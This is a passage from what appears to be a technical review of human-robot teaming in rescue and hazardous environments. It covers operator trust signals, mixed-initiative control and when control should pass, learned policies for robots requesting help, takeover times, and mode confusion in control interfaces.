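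Conlon and colleagues also measured trust by what people did:

control proportion = (robot's moves − operator's moves) / (robot's moves + operator's moves)

If the robot makes 70 moves and the operator makes 30, the result is 0.4, which is the robot's share of the moves minus the operator's. The researchers conclude that reports brought people's reliance closer to the robot's actual ability. A team could compute the same figure from its own logs to see whether operators drive more when the rating is poor.

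Such a report is only as accurate as the simulation behind it. The software in the experiment could simulate the grid that the robot was about to cross. In a collapsed building, the simulation would have to rely on guesses about what lies beyond the next corner, and a rating of "good" might mean only that the robot's map shows no hazards yet. The display should therefore include the main assumption, for example "good, if the corridor is as mapped".

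### Firefighters in a smoky tunnel

The European research project NIFTi tested rescue robots with firefighters in 2011. *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*, by Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues, describes what happened when the robots gained some autonomy. In an early trial, when the robots could only be teleoperated, the firefighters had spent about half their time navigating. The researchers expected that a robot able to drive itself would free the firefighters to look around.

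In December, Italian firefighters each had 45 minutes of training and then 40 minutes to explore a tunnel with a ground robot and a drone. The area was 25 m long and contained smoke, debris and crashed vehicles. The ground robot could drive itself and take spoken instructions. All the operators began by giving the robot a high degree of autonomy, then took back control about 5 m into the tunnel, where the path became harder and there was more to look at.

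The operators often could not tell whether the robot had reached a goal or why it was failing to reach it. In another version of the paper, Kruijff and colleagues add that the robot's actions too often failed or stopped without adequate feedback. The robot's spoken feedback covered whether an action was possible and when it began, so an operator could hear that the robot was setting off and then have to work out from the video why it had stopped.

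Kruijff and colleagues argue that a good briefing is not enough, because expectations keep changing during a mission, especially under stress. This fits what happened in the tunnel, where the operators at first expected the robot to cope, but a few unexplained failures on difficult ground seem to have changed their minds. They then drove by hand, so they had little chance to find out whether the robot could manage the next stretch.

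The researchers observed who was driving but did not measure expectations directly. They acknowledge that the operators may have taken over simply because the automatic driving was slow or failed. They also had no comparison group with better signals. Current robots drive themselves far better, so the 5 m figure is of historical interest, but operators still face the same choice when a robot stops without giving a reason.

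In an exercise earlier that year, loosely defined roles and radio rules did little harm when the situation was calm, but under time pressure they could cause teamwork to break down. Radio and face-to-face conversation became overloaded, and people received orders from several others at once. A robot that announces every action aloud would add to this overload.

### What signals cost

Every signal takes attention. Suppose an operator supervises four robots that each send two messages a minute, and each message takes three seconds to read. The operator then spends 24 seconds of every minute, or 40% of the time, reading. Liu and colleagues similarly note that displaying the robot's estimates divides the operator's attention between steering and reading. Legible movement avoids this division because the operator is already watching the arm.

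Conditions on site also rule out some channels. Smoke hides lights, gestures and projected arrows. Pumps and breathing apparatus drown out speech, thick gloves make touchscreens hard to use, and a headset may not fit under a helmet and mask. Wang and colleagues' headset could show graphics only within a field of view 43 degrees wide. It aligned them by scanning printed codes on the robot and table, which smoke or dust could obscure.

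A clear signal can also make a mistake more convincing. Conlon and colleagues included robots that gave random ratings, because a real robot may be bad at judging itself. Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the software assigns high confidence to the wrong object, and they warn that a decisive movement might then be harder for the operator to ignore. One precaution is to show the evidence beside the software's conclusion, such as the picture in which it detected the valve.

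### Choosing signals by decision

It is better to design signals around the decisions people have to make than to start, as designers often do, with the data a robot already produces and look for room on the screen. For each decision, the team can write down who makes it, how long they have and which fact would change their mind. The signal should deliver that fact through a channel the person can use at that moment. The table applies this to an invented mission in a smoky hall, where a firefighter follows a robot and an operator outside supervises it.

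| Decision | Fact that would change it | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: leave the robot alone or step in? | Why it has stopped, and what it will try next | A line of text with the reason, and the new path on the map |
| Operator: send it down the ramp? | The chance that it will get stuck, and what the estimate assumes | A rating with its main assumption, before the robot sets off |
| Operator: declare the room empty? | Which parts the sensors missed | Unshaded areas on the map |
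| Firefighter: walk past the robot? | Whether it is about to move | None that is reliable in smoke and noise |

The case in the last row needs a different solution. The team could have the robot lock its motors whenever someone comes near, or require the firefighter to radio the operator to hold it still. Under either rule, the firefighter doesn't have to judge through smoke what the robot is about to do.

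The method also shows which signals to remove. If nobody would act differently at 79% battery than at 81%, the number can stay in a menu until the charge approaches what the robot needs to return. Alerts for the operator to intervene also need the right timing, and a transfer of control needs its own messages.

The team must also agree on what silence means. An operator who hears nothing for two minutes may conclude that the search is going well, even though the robot is stuck or its messages are not getting through. A small indicator that updates every few seconds with the robot's current task would let the operator tell these situations apart, and the operator would need to check it only when in doubt.

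## Deciding when control should pass

An operator who can see that a robot has stopped, and why, still has to decide whether to take over or leave it alone. Taking over too soon wastes the robot's autonomy, but waiting too long can leave the robot stuck where nobody can reach it. Designers can give this decision to the operator or the robot's software, or let either make it.

### Three arrangements

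*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) describes a robot with two control modes. In teleoperation, the operator drives the robot with a joystick, and in the automatic mode, the robot drives itself to a point the operator clicks on a map. In one version of the system, only the operator can switch modes, by pressing a button on the joystick. In the other, an example of mixed-initiative control, either the operator or the robot's software can switch. Designers can also let only the software switch, so that the operator has to accept its choice.

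A help request is a milder form of initiative. The robot asks an operator to intervene, but control passes only if the operator agrees.

The best reason to let the operator decide is that the operator knows what the mission is for. Operators can also act before anything goes wrong. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) gives the example of an operator who sees noise in the sensor readings and takes over because the automatic driving is likely to get worse.

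Operators typically fail by not switching modes. *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams* (Jiang and Odom, 2018) cites earlier findings that operators rarely change modes even when it would improve performance, and that people who supervise a robot get bored and neglect it. Habit also affects how often people switch. When Chiou and colleagues tested the same 16 people under two arrangements, those who switched often under one also tended to switch often under the other (*r* = 0.85), but how often they switched had no measurable relation to how well they performed.

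Sometimes the operator can't make the decision. In *Intelligent Robots for Use in Hazardous DOE Environments*, Bruemmer, Marble and colleagues describe a teleoperated robot used for a radiation survey in 2001 at what is now the Idaho National Laboratory, an American nuclear research site. During training, the radio link failed just after the operators had commanded the robot to accelerate, and the robot drove through the walls of a neighbouring test area. On another job, the operators saw the robot start to tip over as it rounded a corner out of a camera's view. It righted itself, but they could have done nothing to help.

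Software can measure a robot's progress many times a second without tiring, and letting it decide when to switch control gives the operator one less thing to think about. But it may detect slow progress without any information about the cause, so it can take control from an operator who is moving the robot slowly on purpose. If only the software can switch control, the operator cannot take it back.

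Mixed-initiative control lets the operator and the software make up for each other's lapses. It typically fails when they keep reversing each other's switches of control.

### Who has the final say

Giving both parties the right to switch control does not settle who has final authority when they disagree. Jiang and Odom describe a long-running dispute over this. Some hold that the operator must have final authority and that only the operator should decide when the automation changes. Others argue that the automation needs final authority when there is too little time for a person to react.

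The dispute is easier to settle for one type of action at a time. Bruemmer and colleagues let their next robot refuse commands that would drive it into an obstacle or tip it over, but they soon saw that operators would sometimes have to override it, for example to push a box out of the way or to touch a surface and take a sample. For pushing, the operator could switch off the collision protection, but the robot could still refuse to push once the resistance passed a set limit. For sampling, the operator could leave only the bump sensors and short-range infrared beams active as last-resort protection.

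Jiang and Odom similarly separate a robot's authority to protect itself from its authority to take over a search. A robot allowed to take over could move to a new area when its operator had spent too long in the old one. Taking over in this way seems much riskier than stopping automatically before a collision. The robot can measure an obstacle, but the operator may have a good reason to linger, such as a faint sound behind a wall.

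### How software can detect a problem

Chiou and colleagues built a switcher that compares the robot's actual speed with an ideal. A route planner uses the destination and a map without unexpected obstacles to calculate how fast the robot should be moving. The difference is the error at that moment:

*e*ₜ = ideal speed − actual speed

A robot often slows down for a second without being in trouble, so the software keeps a running average that gives each new reading a weight of 6%:

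*E*ₜ = 0.06 *e*ₜ + 0.94 *E*ₜ₋₁

In the first version, control passed to the other party whenever *E* exceeded 0.07 m/s. The largest possible error was 0.1 m/s, because the robot could not change speed by more than that at once. If the robot had been moving well and then suddenly stopped, *E* would exceed the threshold after 20 readings, while a single bad reading would add only 0.006 m/s.

The researchers had chosen both settings to best match the moments when operators switched modes in an earlier experiment. But in a pilot test the software switched so often that they abandoned this version. Its replacement classed errors as small, medium or large, with overlapping boundaries, and switched only if the error was large and the robot was not reversing. If the robot was reversing, whoever was in control was probably already trying to get it out of trouble.

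They first tested this version with a simulated robot and 16 people. Noise in the laser scanner made the automatic driving worse in one part of the course, and in another part the operators had to compare pictures of three-dimensional shapes while they drove. The average run took 419 seconds when only the operator could switch, 392 seconds when only the software could, and 374 seconds when both could. Operators reported the highest workload when only they could switch, and the lowest when only the software could.

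However, the same people had tested operator-only switching seven months earlier. They had already driven the course when they tried the other two arrangements, so some of the improvement probably came from practice.

The second experiment avoided this problem by varying the order of the arrangements. Twelve people drove a real robot through offices and a corridor to look for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for victims. The average run took 328 seconds with operator-only switching, significantly less than the 366 seconds with pure teleoperation. Mixed-initiative control averaged 350 seconds, which did not differ significantly from either, so its earlier advantage over operator-only switching did not reappear.

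### The contest for control

Chiou and colleagues blame this result on conflicts over control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, and others struggled to get through a doorway that a box had narrowed. The software treated both as poor performance and switched to automatic driving.

The number of switches supports this explanation. Runs averaged 15.1 switches under mixed-initiative control, compared with 9.1 when only the operator could switch. The software made only 3.4 of the 15.1, so operators made nearly 12, almost three more than when they alone could switch. They probably made some of these switches to undo the software's. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer, although a slow run would itself have given the software more reasons to switch.

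The Idaho researchers had run into the same problem years before. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) describes an early test of a routine that freed the robot when it got stuck. The routine started automatically while the operator was still steering, and video recordings showed the operator and the routine competing for control. The researchers changed the software so that the robot asked for permission first.

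In the 2007 book chapter *Supporting Complex Robot Behaviors with Simple Interaction Tools*, Bruemmer, Gertman and colleagues say that the operators in that test fell into two groups. Those who understood and trusted the robot's behaviour did much better than with plain teleoperation. The others said the robot's initiative confused them, and they did worse than with teleoperation.

The 2005 paper also reports three larger experiments with novices. The first and third compared "safe mode", in which the operator drove and the robot only prevented collisions, with "shared mode", in which the robot drove but gave way temporarily when the operator moved the joystick. In the first, 107 visitors to a science exhibition, aged 3 to 78, had one minute each to find five objects. They found an average of 2.35 in safe mode and 2.87 in shared mode. In the third, 120 people worked in teams of six to find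 three mannequins. The teams took 641 seconds in safe mode and 467 in shared mode.

These results support letting the robot drive, at least indoors and with beginners. They give less guidance on when control should pass, because each participant used only one mode and the operator could always interrupt the robot. The third experiment also showed that human teammates can come into conflict with each other over control. Some drivers refused to turn when their teammates told them to, because they thought the robot would choose a better path.

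The second experiment suggests that a better display can reduce such clashes. Sixty-four people drove in safe mode, half with video and half with a three-dimensional version of the robot's map. The joystick vibrated whenever they tried to drive in a direction the robot had blocked. This happened 14.3 times per run with video and 11.0 times with the map, which showed the same obstacles the software was responding to.

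Bruemmer and colleagues later tried to prevent the contest by limiting both the operator and the robot. In their "collaborative tasking mode", the operator gave the robot a task, such as searching an area, and could change its plan by dragging points on the map. The joystick did not work until the robot had finished. People using this mode made 27 confused joystick movements in total, compared with 59 among people who could interrupt at any time. The first group also answered arithmetic questions on a second screen in about half the time and felt more in control, although they finished the search no sooner.

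Locking the joystick is reasonable in a plywood maze but would be dangerous beside a damaged reactor, where the operator must always be able to stop the robot. A gentler measure would prevent the software from repeating a switch that the operator has just reversed, unless something has changed. The interface could also have an "inspecting" button that pauses the software's check for slow progress. This button could have let the operators who approached the hazard signs keep control without a struggle.

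### When help is worth an interruption

If the robot asks instead of switching, the operator can simply ignore a bad request, so a contest is less likely. But a request for help, like a question about the goal, takes the operator's attention, so the robot should ask only when the expected gain exceeds the cost of interrupting:

*V* × (*p*ₕ − *p*ₐ) > *c*

Here *V* is the value of getting the robot moving again, *p*ₕ is the probability that it recovers with help, *p*ₐ is the probability that it recovers alone, and *c* is the loss from the interruption. *V* and *c* can be in any unit, such as minutes of mission time, as long as both use the same one.

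In an invented example, recovery is worth 100 units. The robot's probability of recovering is 0.2 alone, 0.5 with a novice's help, and 0.8 with an expert's help. A novice's help is worth 100 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 30 units, and an expert's is worth 60. If interrupting either person subtracts 40 units, the robot should call the expert but not the novice.

Asking for help is therefore not always worthwhile, even when a robot is likely to fail on its own. The novice in the example would more than double the robot's chance of recovery, but the loss from interrupting the novice's other work would outweigh that benefit. If the novice had little else to do and the loss were only 20 units, the call would be worthwhile.

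The operator may also miss or ignore an alert. If the expert responds to only 60% of alerts, and an unanswered alert is as distracting as any other, the expected gain falls to 0.6 × 60 = 36 units. This is less than the loss from distracting the expert, so the robot should not call the expert either.

Timing matters too. Suppose the robot can first spend ten seconds trying to free itself, without affecting the expert's chance of success afterwards. Calling the expert at once is worth

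0.8 × 100 − 40 = 40 units

Trying first, and calling only after a failure, is worth

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (0.8 × 100 − 40) = 52 units

minus whatever the delay costs. After the failed attempt, the robot's chance of recovering alone may be close to zero. A novice's help would then be worth 50 units, so even the novice would be worth calling.

However, the attempt might make things worse. If it wedges the robot further into the rubble and lowers the expert's chance of success to 0.5, the value of trying first falls to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 100 − 40) = 28 units, and the robot should call at once. A good policy for requesting help therefore has to account for what could happen next as well as the present chance of success.

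### How novices and experienced operators step in

The gap between novices and experts in the example is invented, but a study from Australia's CSIRO suggests a real one exists. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025) had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and only five were experienced.

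The researchers had recorded the robot's journeys in advance, so all participants saw the same events. In each tunnel the robot eventually ran into difficulty, for example by getting stuck in a narrow passage or at a dead end. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. Placing the waypoint ended the session, and the researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

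Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall, while the experienced users gave the robot more time to recover. One experienced user thought afterwards that they had still stepped in too early, because the robot had seemed about to correct itself.

The robot explored significantly more ground after an experienced or intermediate user intervened than it did alone. Novices' interventions brought no significant gain, and some made matters worse. Experienced users tended to point the robot away from the trouble spot, while in one tunnel less experienced users sent it into the narrow passage where it was likely to get stuck.

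In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made no serious mistake until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected the mistake.

Asking operators how good they are would not solve the problem. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, intermediate users 4.2 and experienced users 6.8, yet the intermediate users' interventions were much more useful than the novices'.

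The study included only five experienced users, too few to describe experienced operators in general. Its statistical tests also treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so the differences look more certain than they are. Because each session ended after one waypoint, novices could not correct a bad one, although they could in a real mission.

Most participants, especially novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. This makes sense for people who find it hard to judge when a robot needs help. A well-timed request can bring help sooner, but it doesn't stop a novice from placing a poor waypoint.

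### Teaching a robot when to ask

Many robots ask for help according to fixed thresholds. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, uses a typical rule as a comparison. The robot sends an alert if it has moved less than 4 cm in over 12 seconds, or if the area it has explored has not grown for 10 seconds. Such rules are easy to understand and check, but they don't account for who the operator is or whether the robot is about to free itself.

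Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network to make the decision instead. Its inputs are a short history of the robot's speed, changes in position, explored area and time since the last alert, along with maps of how hard the nearby ground is to cross. The history lets the network distinguish a robot that is slowing to a stop from one that is recovering.

The network also makes two auxiliary predictions, each between 0 and 1, of how much progress will follow if the robot continues alone and if a person intervenes. These correspond roughly to *p*ₐ and *p*ₕ in the rule above, but they do not determine whether an alert is sent. They are meant to help the network learn features of the situation that are useful for that decision.

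A separate output estimates the total future reward, *Q*, of asking for help and of carrying on, and the robot does whichever scores higher. During training, the network adjusts these estimates towards

*Q*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ≈ *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*r*ₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max *Q*(*z*ₜ₊ₙ, *a*′)

where *z* is the network's summary of recent events, *a* is the choice to ask or carry on, and *r* is the reward at each step. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The last term is the estimated value of the best choice *n* steps later, so the network can learn that an alert now might prevent a long delay.

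The rewards are as follows:

- The robot gains 1 point for each step in which the explored area grows, and loses 1 for each step in which it does not.
- If an alert leads to an intervention and the explored area then grows by *A*, the robot gains 1 + 10 / (1 + *e*⁻ᴬ) points. This is just over 6 points for a tiny gain and approaches 11 for a large one.
- If the intervention brings no progress, the robot loses 1 point.
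- If nobody responds to the alert, the robot loses 1 point if it makes progress anyway and gains 1 if it stays stuck.

These rewards discourage useless alerts but contain no direct equivalent of *c*. A helpful alert earns the same points whether the operator is idle or in the middle of an urgent radio call. The reward for a successful intervention also credits the operator with all the progress that follows, including any that the robot would have made alone. To check whether the interventions contributed to this progress, the researchers replayed 40 situations in simulation with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 m² more on average with help, so the interventions did contribute.

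The network was trained offline, learning from existing records without trying out its own decisions on a robot. The records covered 134 simulated missions from the same research as the 27-person study, and the researchers added simulated interventions to make them more varied. A network trained this way can easily overrate choices that rarely appear in its data, because it can't try them and correct its estimates. The researchers therefore used a method that lowers the network's estimates for such choices.

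They then compared several policies in simulated tunnels with simulated novices and experts, who always responded at once. With experts, the robot explored an average of 232 m² using the learned policy and 199 m² using the threshold rule. With novices, the averages were 217 and 190 m².

Another policy, close to the simple decision rule, asked for help whenever the prediction was below 0.2 for the robot alone and above 0.2 for human help. Under this policy, the robot explored 219 m² with experts and 205 m² with novices, so the policy achieved more than half of the improvement. The auxiliary predictions were also important to the learned policy. When the researchers trained it without them, the robot explored 199 m² with novices, less than under the simple policy.

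### The trial with a real robot

Jiang and colleagues also tested the learned policy outdoors with 20 people and a Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Each person supervised three ten-minute missions in random order: one without alerts, one with threshold alerts and one with learned alerts. They placed waypoints when they thought the robot needed help, and also had to keep checking pictures of objects it had detected. The table shows the averages.

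| Measure | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to a successful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time to recover after an alert | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored 14% more ground than with threshold alerts and 19% more than without alerts. Both differences were statistically significant. Workload was also significantly lower with learned alerts than with threshold alerts or no alerts, but recovery time and trust did not change significantly. Participants rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful, even though the missions went better with learned alerts.

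Multiplying the number of alerts by the success rate gives a rough count of outcomes per mission. Threshold alerts led to about eight successful interventions and nine wasted alerts, while learned alerts led to about seven successful interventions and four wasted alerts. The learned policy therefore seems to have mainly cut wasted alerts. That reduction doesn't fully explain why the robot explored more ground. The interventions may have come at better moments, or people may have had more attention to spare for them.

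This is good evidence that learned timing can beat a fixed rule, especially since the network had trained only in simulation. But it comes from one robot, one site and one kind of task. The reported measures also leave out how accurately people checked the pictures, so some people may have supervised the robot better by neglecting that task.

Most participants were novices, so the trial provides little evidence about experienced operators. The benefit could be larger or smaller for them. Their help is more useful, which is a reason to ask for it more often, but they also notice more problems unaided, and an alert about a problem they have already seen only distracts them. The only evidence that the policy works with experts comes from simulation. The simulated experts were modelled on the five experienced users and the best-performing intermediate users in the 27-person study.

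The trial also compared only ways of asking for help. The robot never took control from the operator, so the trial doesn't show whether a learned policy would have prevented the contests over control in the older experiments. Asking is still safer when the operator may have a good reason for what looks like poor progress. When there is no time for an answer, such as just before a collision, the robot has to act first and report afterwards.

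### Estimating the odds

A team without a trained network can estimate the probabilities from its own records, but those estimates may be biased. Operators tend to leave the robot alone when a problem looks easy, so the cases without help will make the robot seem better at recovering than it is. To reduce this bias, the team could leave the robot alone in a random selection of safe situations during practice and count how often it gets free.

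If the robot recovered on its own in 6 of 30 cases, its estimated recovery rate would be 20%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. In the earlier example, the novice's help would then be worth between 13 and 40 units and the expert's between 43 and 70. At an interruption cost of 40 units, the robot should still call only the expert, so even this rough estimate would be good enough.

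## Carrying out the hand-off and handing back

An operator who answers a help request does not yet control the robot. The robot may still be moving, the hand controller may point in a different direction from the robot's arm, and the operator may have spent the past ten minutes on something else. The operator and robot have to resolve these problems before the operator gives the first command.

Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, knew of no published description of how driverless cars and remote operators pass control back and forth, so they asked nine teleoperation experts to describe the process. In the resulting outline, the car brings itself to a safe state and notifies the operator, who assesses the situation before taking over. The car takes back control once the operator has guided it back to a safe state and it has checked that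 it can drive itself. Few of the steps came from more than three experts, and about half came from only one, so the overall outline is better supported than its details.

In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025) built a comparable sequence into a robot arm that tightens bolts on pipe joints. They tested it in a laboratory, on a task from a planned facility for testing fusion-reactor materials. The arm carries out each step by itself, and an operator approves the step before the next begins. If something goes wrong, the operator can tell the arm to repeat the step, or can take over with a hand controller that reproduces the forces on the tool.

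### The sequence, step by step

The table combines these two designs with some common-sense additions.

| Step | Choices | Common error | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot reaches a state it can hold | Stop on the spot, return to the last safe position, or let go and withdraw | It stops where it cannot stay, such as on loose rubble | Its tilt, position or motor temperature keeps changing after the alert |
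| It reports what happened and what it tried | Text, a mark on the map, or a short replay | It reports only that it has failed | The operator repeats an attempt that has already failed |
| The operator takes in the situation and acknowledges | A click, or a reply that names the robot and the problem | The operator acknowledges the alert just to silence it | The first command comes almost at once, and a correction follows |
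| Control switches | All at once, after the controls line up, or gradually | The joystick is off-centre at the moment of the switch | The robot jerks |
| Both confirm the new mode | A colour, a text label, or a small test movement | The display shows the mode that the operator requested, not the one the robot is in | A command has no effect, or moves the wrong part |
| Control returns | The operator presses a button, lets go of the controls, or sets a point where the robot resumes | The robot resumes with an outdated plan | It repeats or undoes the operator's work |

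Stopping is often the best way to reach a safe state, but not always. After a fault, Pagliara and colleagues' software returns the arm to its last known safe state before letting the operator repeat the step or take over.

A good report can be very short. For example, a robot might send, "Stopped at door 14. Left track slipping on gravel. Reversed twice, moved 3 cm. Stable here, battery allows nine minutes." The operator then knows not to try reversing again and has time to look around before touching the controls.

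Switching to manual control with a hand controller needs care because the controller and the arm will have moved out of alignment while the robot was working alone. In Pagliara and colleagues' system, the operator first turns the controller's stylus until its orientation matches the tool's. The arm's software also ignores any commanded position too far from the current one, so a bad match cannot make the arm jump across the workspace.

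### The out-of-the-loop problem

Of the six steps, taking in the situation is the hardest to speed up. People who have only been watching a machine tend to have poor situation awareness when they take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. For example, an operator who watches a robot drive down a corridor may never notice that it keeps drifting to the left. More reliable robots can make this worse, because an operator who has to step in only once an hour has more time to lose track of what the robot is doing.

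Schuster and Jentsch (2013), in *Increasing Robot Autonomy Effectively Using the Science of Teams*, proposed keeping operators involved by making their work and the robot's depend on shared information, even when the robot does all the physical work. For example, if an operator and a robot monitor different rooms in one building, people who leave one room may turn up in the other, so what each finds is relevant to the other's work. Schuster and Jentsch did not test this proposal, which would also use some of the attention that the robot's autonomy is supposed to free.

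Another remedy is to show the operator what just happened. *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy* describes a system that keeps a running record of recent data and replays it to the operator when one of a team of construction robots asks for help. In experiments that varied the recording's length and content, 5 to 10 seconds of one raw video feed worked best. Watching the replay takes time, so it is useful only if the robot can wait.

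### How long people need

Most measurements come from cars that drive themselves until they meet something they cannot handle. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when another task has occupied their minds.

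A driver who has taken over may still not know what is going on. *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, from the German insurance industry's accident research group UDV, reports a simulator experiment with 60 people aged 20 to 76. The table shows when 90% of them had reached each stage after a very distracting drive.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
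| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First glances at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s |

The researchers treated those glances as signs of situation awareness. By this measure, many drivers controlled the car for several seconds before they knew what was around it. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite a shorter time of about 7 seconds for visually distracted drivers to regain situation awareness. The measured time depends partly on what counts as awareness.

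A fast takeover can mean that the person has not assessed the situation. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which drivers had between 4 and 6 seconds before they reached fog. The extra time made no significant difference, apparently because people reacted to the request immediately without assessing the situation. In another study, people preferred to get an explanation 30 seconds before the critical point and the request 15 seconds before it, rather than both at once, probably because they could think about the problem before they had to act.

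### From cars and aircraft to remote robots

The driving figures are probably too short for a remote operator. A driver sits inside the vehicle, looks through the windscreen and feels it move. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) notes that a remote operator gets everything through sensors, a data link and a screen, with a delay in both directions. It also cites earlier findings that people who watched a remote scene on video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects. Mutzenich (2022), in a thesis on automated vehicles, says that remote operators will inevitably have less situation awareness than someone in the vehicle.

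Drivers also know what a road looks like and whether their car is upright. A rescue robot may be on its side in a room that nobody recognises, and an operator who supervises several robots first has to work out which one needs help. But a ground robot can often wait, unlike a car on a motorway, so its operator can take longer and do a better job.

The order of events in a car hand-off should carry over to robots better than the times do. People are likely to have their hands on the controls before they understand the situation, whether they are in a car or at a robot's control desk. Pilots also lose awareness when automation flies the aircraft. But they sit inside it and train on it extensively, so their reaction times would be a poor guide to those of a firefighter with an afternoon's practice on a robot.

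### A time budget

A team can check in advance whether an operator will be able to take over in time:

link delay + noticing + understanding + acting < time the robot can hold safely

Link delay adds time in both directions, since the alert has to reach the operator and the first command has to get back. To act, the operator has to take hold of the controls and give that command. In 20 trials by Pagliara and colleagues, an operator took 3 to 10 seconds to stop the arm, line up the hand controller and engage it. This is one of the few such figures for a robot, but it comes from a single experienced operator on a link with almost no delay.

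Suppose the link takes one second each way, and an operator who is busy with another robot needs 8 seconds to notice an alert. The driving results suggest about 10 seconds between a first look and signs of awareness, so 20 seconds is a cautious guess for the operator of a remote robot. Acting takes another 10 seconds, based on the slow end of the bolting trials. The table applies these times to a robot that has stopped on a flat floor and to one that is pulling a sprung lever with an arm whose motor overheats after 30 seconds.

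| | Stopped on a flat floor | Pulling a sprung lever | Pulling a sprung lever, with the operator called first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link delay | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Noticing | 8 s | 8 s | 1 s |
| Understanding | 20 s | 20 s | 5 s |
| Acting | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| **Total** | **40 s** | **40 s** | **18 s** |
| Robot can hold for | 600 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Result | Passes | Fails by 10 s | Passes with 12 s to spare |

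The robot on the floor has so much time that the exact figures hardly matter. The robot at the lever fails, and a louder alarm would not be enough, because the total would be 32 seconds even if the operator noticed at once.

In the last column, the robot calls the operator before it starts to pull. This is better because the operator does most of the noticing and understanding while the motor is still cool. The team could also change how the robot holds. If the lever can safely return to its starting position, the robot could ease it back, let go and wait for as long as its battery lasts. The pull would then have to start again, and the team would have to check beforehand that the valve is safe in that position.

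Teams should use slow times in this sum, not averages, because if the robot can hold only for the average time that operators need, about half of hand-offs will come too late. The sum also assumes that the robot sends an alert. In their tunnel study, Jiang and colleagues set the reference point for intervening at 10 seconds after the robot got stuck. If an operator waits that long without an alert, the wait adds 10 seconds to the sum.

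The budget covers only the time to gain control, and solving the problem can take much longer. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study of teleoperated bolting at the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment in Britain. The median time for one bolt was 163 to 240 seconds, depending on the operator's experience, and a single setback could add more than ten minutes. An operator who takes over the sprung lever should therefore bring the arm to a position it can hold before thinking about the valve.

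### Mode confusion and the Hector interface

Mode confusion occurs when the operator's understanding of who is in control, or of what the controls do, does not match the state of the robot's software. If each waits for the other, the robot stands still for no apparent reason. If both steer, they compete for control of the joystick. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) describes a third form as well known from aircraft. The pilot hands control to the autopilot, which then does something the pilot does not understand.

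Hector UI, the Darmstadt group's rescue-robot interface, is one attempt to prevent this. Its three control levels differ in what they leave to the operator.

| Level | What the robot does | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory | Carries out a whole mission | Pause, resume or stop the mission, skip a task or go back one, and answer questions such as whether a detected shape is a victim |
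| High-level | Carries out one action, such as driving to a waypoint or aiming the arm's camera | Which action comes next, its target and some of its settings |
| Direct | Follows the gamepad, and works out the arm's joint angles | Every movement |

Operators often move between levels during a mission, so the interface needs to make the current mode obvious. Its entire colour scheme changes with the mode: blue for autonomous, orange for teleoperation, vermilion for manipulation with the arm, and bluish green for safe. A separate symbol shows what the gamepad controls.

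The vermilion mode exists because operators sometimes thought the gamepad controlled the arm when it was still set to drive the robot. Fabian and von Stryk report that when operators pushed a stick to move the gripper, the whole robot moved, causing several minor collisions. Giving manipulation its own colour is a sensible response, but they do not say whether the collisions stopped.

Colours help only if people learn what they mean. Wolf and Diermeyer's interface turns from green to blue when the vehicle needs human input, whereas in Hector blue means the robot is working by itself. An operator who switched between the two systems could easily misread the blue. Within Hector, orange can mean teleoperation, a warning or a cancelled task. A written label such as "YOU are driving" would avoid this problem.

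The experts in Wolf and Diermeyer's study agreed that operators need to know who has control. They rated 57 kinds of information from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary). Those who considered remote assistance rated information about who currently has control at least 1.5 at every stage, and 2 during teleoperation and while control was returning to the vehicle.

The label must show the mode that the robot reports. If the display changes as soon as the operator clicks "Take control" and the command never arrives, the operator will believe that the robot is waiting when it is still driving. Hector can show the reported state for some of its switches. A button for the gripper's lamp, for example, can take its state from the robot's own messages, so every open copy of the interface shows the same thing.

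### Giving control back

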